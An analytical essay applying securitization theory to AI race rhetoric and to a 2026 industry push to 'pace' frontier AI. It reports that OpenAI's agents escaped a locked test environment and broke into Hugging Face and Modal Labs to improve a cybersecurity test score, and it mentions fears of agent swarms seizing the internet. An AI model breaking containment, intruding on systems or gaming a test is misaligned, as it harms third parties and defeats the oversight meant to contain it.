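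The White House's AI Action Plan supports research into how AI models reach their answers and how to control them. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the plan's admission that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks". The administration says it wants this research because the armed forces cannot easily use systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. It thus supports safety research that helps the country win the race, but opposes safety rules that it thinks would slow the country down.

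Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative" in a statement published with the plan and quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. But dominance is a larger aim than survival. In his essay, Aschenbrenner writes about whether democracy will last the century, while much of the plan is about growth, jobs and who sets global standards. By the Copenhagen School's definition, the plan is a weaker securitizing move than the essay, even though it came from people with far more power.

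### Rivalry and shared dangers

Nathan Sears doubted that a race of this kind could protect anyone from a shared danger. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, he studied why macrosecuritization fails, using ten cases in which people had presented something as a threat to all humanity, from atomic weapons in the 1940s to climate change and AI. No world government can act on such a warning, so the response depends on the great powers. They hear both that the technology endangers everyone and that a rival with the technology endangers them. When the rivalry is intense, governments usually act on the second claim and build the technology they were supposed to restrain.

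His main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Other attempts did better, including those on biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer.

These successes are only a limited guide to AI. Countries gave up no military advantage when they stopped using the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Ten cases are also too few to show how much the framing matters. Rivalry may cause both the talk of national security and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the talk would not help much.

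Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay soon after it appeared. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". His main complaint is that Aschenbrenner presents the race as a forecast while helping to start it. A government AGI project would cost so much that it would probably happen only if officials believed national survival depended on it, and essays like this one help to persuade them.

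Futerman also doubts that a country would use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after it was clear that Germany did not have one. Officials who have spent years describing second place as fatal would have to decide, at the most tense moment, that it was safe to wait. Aschenbrenner says a lead would make a pause possible, but he does little to show that anyone would choose one. This is a serious problem because his whole argument about safety depends on that choice.

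The two men also disagree about treaties. If superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear weapons, the second country has a reason to attack before the first finishes building it. Aschenbrenner agrees that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous". Futerman infers that both sides might prefer a deal in which neither builds superintelligence, and that such a deal should be easier to reach than a nuclear one was in 1946, because neither side has the weapon yet. He also thinks each side could watch for cheating, since the work needs so much money and equipment. Aschenbrenner expects the largest data centre to need 100 gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide. But he attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which a country could develop in secret. So whether a treaty could work depends partly on how much progress would still be possible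 without huge data centres.

National securitization is sometimes compatible with protecting everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government that feared a biological attack on its own citizens could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would also make people in other countries safer. Similarly, the US government might make AI companies secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to stop China from copying them. The same security measures would keep the weights from terrorists, so Aschenbrenner's advice to protect them is useful even to people who reject his reasons for it.

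Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also cite biological weapons, which states first gave up for reasons of national security and only later banned by treaty. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. But they are still right that measures against misuse or loss of control tend to help other countries, while those meant only to beat a rival give it a reason to speed up.

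### Does deregulation make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests whether racing would make a country safer, as the race argument claims. He calls this argument "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up oversight now to gain a lead that will keep it safe later. He finds it in politicians' speeches and in statements by AI companies, including some whose leaders had signed the extinction statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress two months after signing that a pause would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

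Giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and the extra speed brings more security than the rules would have. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, according to the 2025 AI Index. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. He also expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally to lead companies to release AGI they cannot control.

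Abiri's argument about the lead is strong against Vance and weaker against Aschenbrenner, who thinks that even a few months could decide everything once AI starts to improve itself. Aschenbrenner also expects China to catch up by stealing American secrets, which is why he wants strict security rules. The claim that regulation imposes little burden is harder to judge, because much of the research Abiri relies on concerns environmental rules. AI companies might have less time to adapt than car makers, who had years to adjust to emissions standards. The argument about biological weapons does not depend on either point, because if a model can help a small group make such a weapon, it hardly matters which country trained it.

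Abiri makes his own threat claim, that deregulating in the name of national security endangers it, much as both sides in Malaysia claimed to defend national security against the other. This is counter-securitization in the wider sense. He blames companies and politicians for promoting the idea, but he identifies the policy as the danger and asks for ordinary regulation.

It is also unclear how far China is racing. Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, where officials in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services, though he admits his evidence there is more circumstantial. But they kept security assessments and strict content rules, so competition did not stop them from regulating. Transformer reports that the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power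 into one place, as a state AGI project would probably require.

Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted this. He wrote that the Communist Party had not yet recognized the importance of AGI but would do so as the technology improved. That makes his claim hard to disprove, and American talk of a race may be what convinces the party. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's plan made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. This is one person's account, but it describes the effect that Sears's theory would predict.

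### Do governments act on the race?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubted in March 2025 that officials were taking this very seriously. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he uses "securitisation" to mean a shift of control over AI from civilians and companies to the national security services, and he saw little sign of it. Pentagon contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like car makers than arms manufacturers.

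Leicht thinks the government has good reasons not to take over AI development. Customers and investors already pay companies for faster progress, so the government doesn't need to fund it, and many of Trump's allies in the technology industry want it to stay out. He argues that people keep predicting a takeover partly because the prediction helps them. AI companies might gain protection from new competitors, defence firms might win contracts, and safety advocates might finally get Republicans to listen to them. If enough people prepare for a takeover, they may bring it about.

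Leicht's evidence was fair when he wrote, before the government interventions of 2026. His definition is also stricter than the Copenhagen School's, since an audience can accept that something threatens the nation without putting the army in charge of it. The chip controls of 2022 were already an unusual measure, and Transformer's account suggests that fear of China shaped much of Biden's AI policy.

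American officials have largely accepted that China is a threat but disagree about how to respond. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, while Trump's plan leaves development to private companies. The Biden administration tried to win by keeping advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with him and called the export controls "misguided". Anthropic wanted the controls tightened, also citing competition with China.

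## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

In 2026, while still pressing for tighter chip controls, Anthropic began asking American AI companies, including itself, to slow down work on "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. Its main rivals soon agreed. The companies call this "pacing", by which they mean slowing progress without stopping it.

### The July letter

The first collective request followed an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

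A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it and that both companies had endorsed it. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. An early count put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, so the letter is better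 evidence of what senior researchers thought than of opinion across the industry.

The signatories asked for the option to slow down, without saying that anyone should yet, and never mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz thinks they were deliberately vague and right to be, because people who disagree about the size of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that "emerging risks" might mean software that breaks out of a test or machines that replace humanity. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter was an incomplete securitizing move, but for the opposite reason, since the employees made a request without making the threat clear.

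### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face break-in worried him because a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

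He also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were so weak that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rival Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, and that two other rivals, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day.

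The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Congress passed no law. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how soon a new model could help build the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and that the government could block training or releases. They also describe a memo in which OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

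The power to block training would be large, but Amodei wants Congress to grant it by ordinary legislation. He comes closest to asking for an exception to the rules in the September essay, where he says some forms of coordination between companies would need the government's help. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

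David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected to that part. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should stop asking for a waiver from competition law "so you can form a cartel", and stop seeking an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products. If they did not slow down by themselves, he added, everyone would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

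Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, against the November plan. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while businesses with small custom models cannot. He had first made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

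By the five-question test, Sacks's cartel charge alleges a motive but not a threat. Cartels overcharge customers and shut out competitors, but Sacks did not say that this one would endanger anyone's survival, and his remedy was an existing branch of law. His reply is therefore closest to desecuritization, like Andreessen's complaint about Bootleggers. On the same day in September, however, Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. That threat claim was counter-securitization in the wider sense.

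Amodei answered part of the charge in November, writing that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for the harm it causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would be unlikely to accept that liability. His proposals also cover only frontier models, so a business with a small custom model might escape most of the cost, depending on where Congress drew the line. Sacks has a stronger point about voluntary action. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks, so a company can do something alone, though a much longer delay would face the competitive pressure that the July signatories described.

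A company's interests can also undermine its authority as a speaker, even if its warning is true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf does not want it deciding how fast the industry should go. In the theory's terms, he accepts much of the threat claim but denies that Amodei is an authorised speaker on the remedy.

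### The threat from China as a reply

Trump answered Amodei a day after the September essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some "guardrails" but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he criticized Amodei by name.

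Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had described the danger from China more starkly. He said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow", which is almost word for word how the Copenhagen School describes an existential threat. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) was published three days before Amodei's essay. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he had already called China's getting ahead the country's biggest AI risk in June. His claim therefore began as a competing securitization. Trump then used the same threat to reject a slowdown, which made it counter-securitization in the wider sense.

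Neither man's remarks clearly fit the narrow sense. Trump's phrase "negative forces" sounds like an accusation, but he did not say who these forces were or what they endangered. The commentator Elliot Leavy came closer in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), which presents the plan itself as help for a rival, although helping a rival is less serious than threatening the nation's survival.

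### Government action against Anthropic

Officials called Anthropic a security risk in a separate dispute. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that such surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without people. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label usually associated with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI workers urged their employers to resist the same pressure.

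The designation resembles narrow counter-securitization in one respect, in that a government named a company as a danger to national security. But it followed the company's refusal to supply a service, and the dispute was over who decides how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic's remark about unreliable weapons was a safety claim, though a much smaller one than its warnings about losing control of AI. Unless officials were really punishing the company for those warnings, the designation was not a response to them.

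The second action came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Concern about what the newest models could do would explain both restrictions better than revenge on Anthropic for speaking of danger. An October analysis in Lawfare called the outcome a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order on AI that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, which makes its reasons hard to check.

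The June order also makes it harder to describe the administration as opposed to safety rules. It opposed the approval process Amodei proposed, yet it had used a national security tool to keep finished models off the market. In the theory's terms, the order was an unusual measure without much of a public securitizing move, since officials acted first and explained little.

### Pacing and chip controls together

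Anthropic had also been making a national threat claim. In May it published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead in AI and another in which the Chinese Communist Party is close behind. It urged the government to tighten controls on computing power and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the output of better ones. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was still pressing for tighter export controls in mid-July, two weeks before Amodei signed the pacing letter.

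In his September essay, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", and says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Chip controls would then give more time for safety by lengthening the lead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a lead has room to be careful.

Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey the Communist Party. This criticism is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases: Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to act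 against Taiwan or the American AI industry before it lost the chance.

The cap on pacing also shows that Amodei puts the threat of losing the lead to China ahead of the threat of unsafe superintelligence when the two conflict. Suppose the United States is one year ahead and making superintelligence safe would take three. Amodei's rule allows a delay of one year, after which companies must speed up again even if superintelligence is still unsafe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the American lead is in fact far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years and so requires a deal with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause research now, partly to convince Beijing that they are serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail.

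Lifland accepts the threat Amodei describes but rejects his remedy as too weak, which is the distinction Salter drew. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, does the same more impatiently. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

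Chip controls might help the United States reach a deal with China as well as stay ahead of it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He suggests using the threat of trade restrictions to win an agreement that slows both countries. This would work only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would ease the restrictions in return. If they think the aim is to keep China behind forever, they have little reason to negotiate, a pattern Sears found in earlier rivalries.

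The US government also combined the two approaches that autumn. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, it agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement. Also in November, a new American rule on advanced chips took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around the earlier controls.

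### The security trap

People who raise an alarm may lose control of what happens next. He and Feng (2026), in *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry*, call this a "security trap". They study climate diplomacy in the Pacific, where small island states presented climate change as a security threat. This brought them attention, recognition and money, but it also risked drawing in stronger countries that had their own ideas about security and could take over the agenda. The weaker side can respond by narrowing its security language while still insisting that the problem is urgent, and by building its own institutions. He and Feng call this response "strategic desecuritization".

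The trap only partly fits the AI dispute. AI companies are weaker than the US government, which controls exports and is a major customer, and they are asking it for new powers that it could use for purposes they dislike. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because it wanted export controls used against China, and the government then used them on Anthropic's models. There is no evidence, however, that Anthropic's warnings led to that order. The cases also differ because the island states were trying to protect their freedom to run their own affairs, while the companies are asking the government to restrict theirs.

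The larger difficulty is that a security trap closes when a powerful actor embraces the issue and redefines it, and the stronger side has mostly declined to take up the alarm. Trump dismissed the warnings and then settled for a voluntary accord. The careful wording of the July letter resembles strategic desecuritization, but Mowshowitz says it was meant to attract more signatures and does not suggest that it was also meant to keep the government at a distance. For now, the trap is a risk that the companies would face if Congress gave them what they want.

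### Who accepts the warning?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between pacing and racing. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat alignment as one defence among many. If they are right, both threat claims overestimate how quickly AI's effects would arrive. A better model would not quickly give China military dominance, because its army would still have to build the weapons and learn to use them, and rapid progress in the laboratory would not lead straight to disaster.

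Their reply is closest to desecuritization, since it shifts the discussion from emergency to preparation. But the argument about bottlenecks applies better to the economy than to cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any organisation having to adopt them. Resilience would still help against cyberattacks, since companies with stronger defences are harder to attack.

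Officials have divided over the warning. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called recent behaviour by AI models "a warning shot to us all". They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Members of Congress asked the House speaker to keep them in session so they could act. But in *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw the leaders of AI companies as a political liability, though politicians who distance themselves from these leaders may still believe the warning.

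Voters' motives are harder to determine. Berkowitz describes people as panicked about doom, but Superville and Tang report that much of the anger is about data centres using up farmland and water and raising electricity bills. Someone who opposes a data centre for those reasons may support limits on AI without believing that anyone is about to lose control of it.
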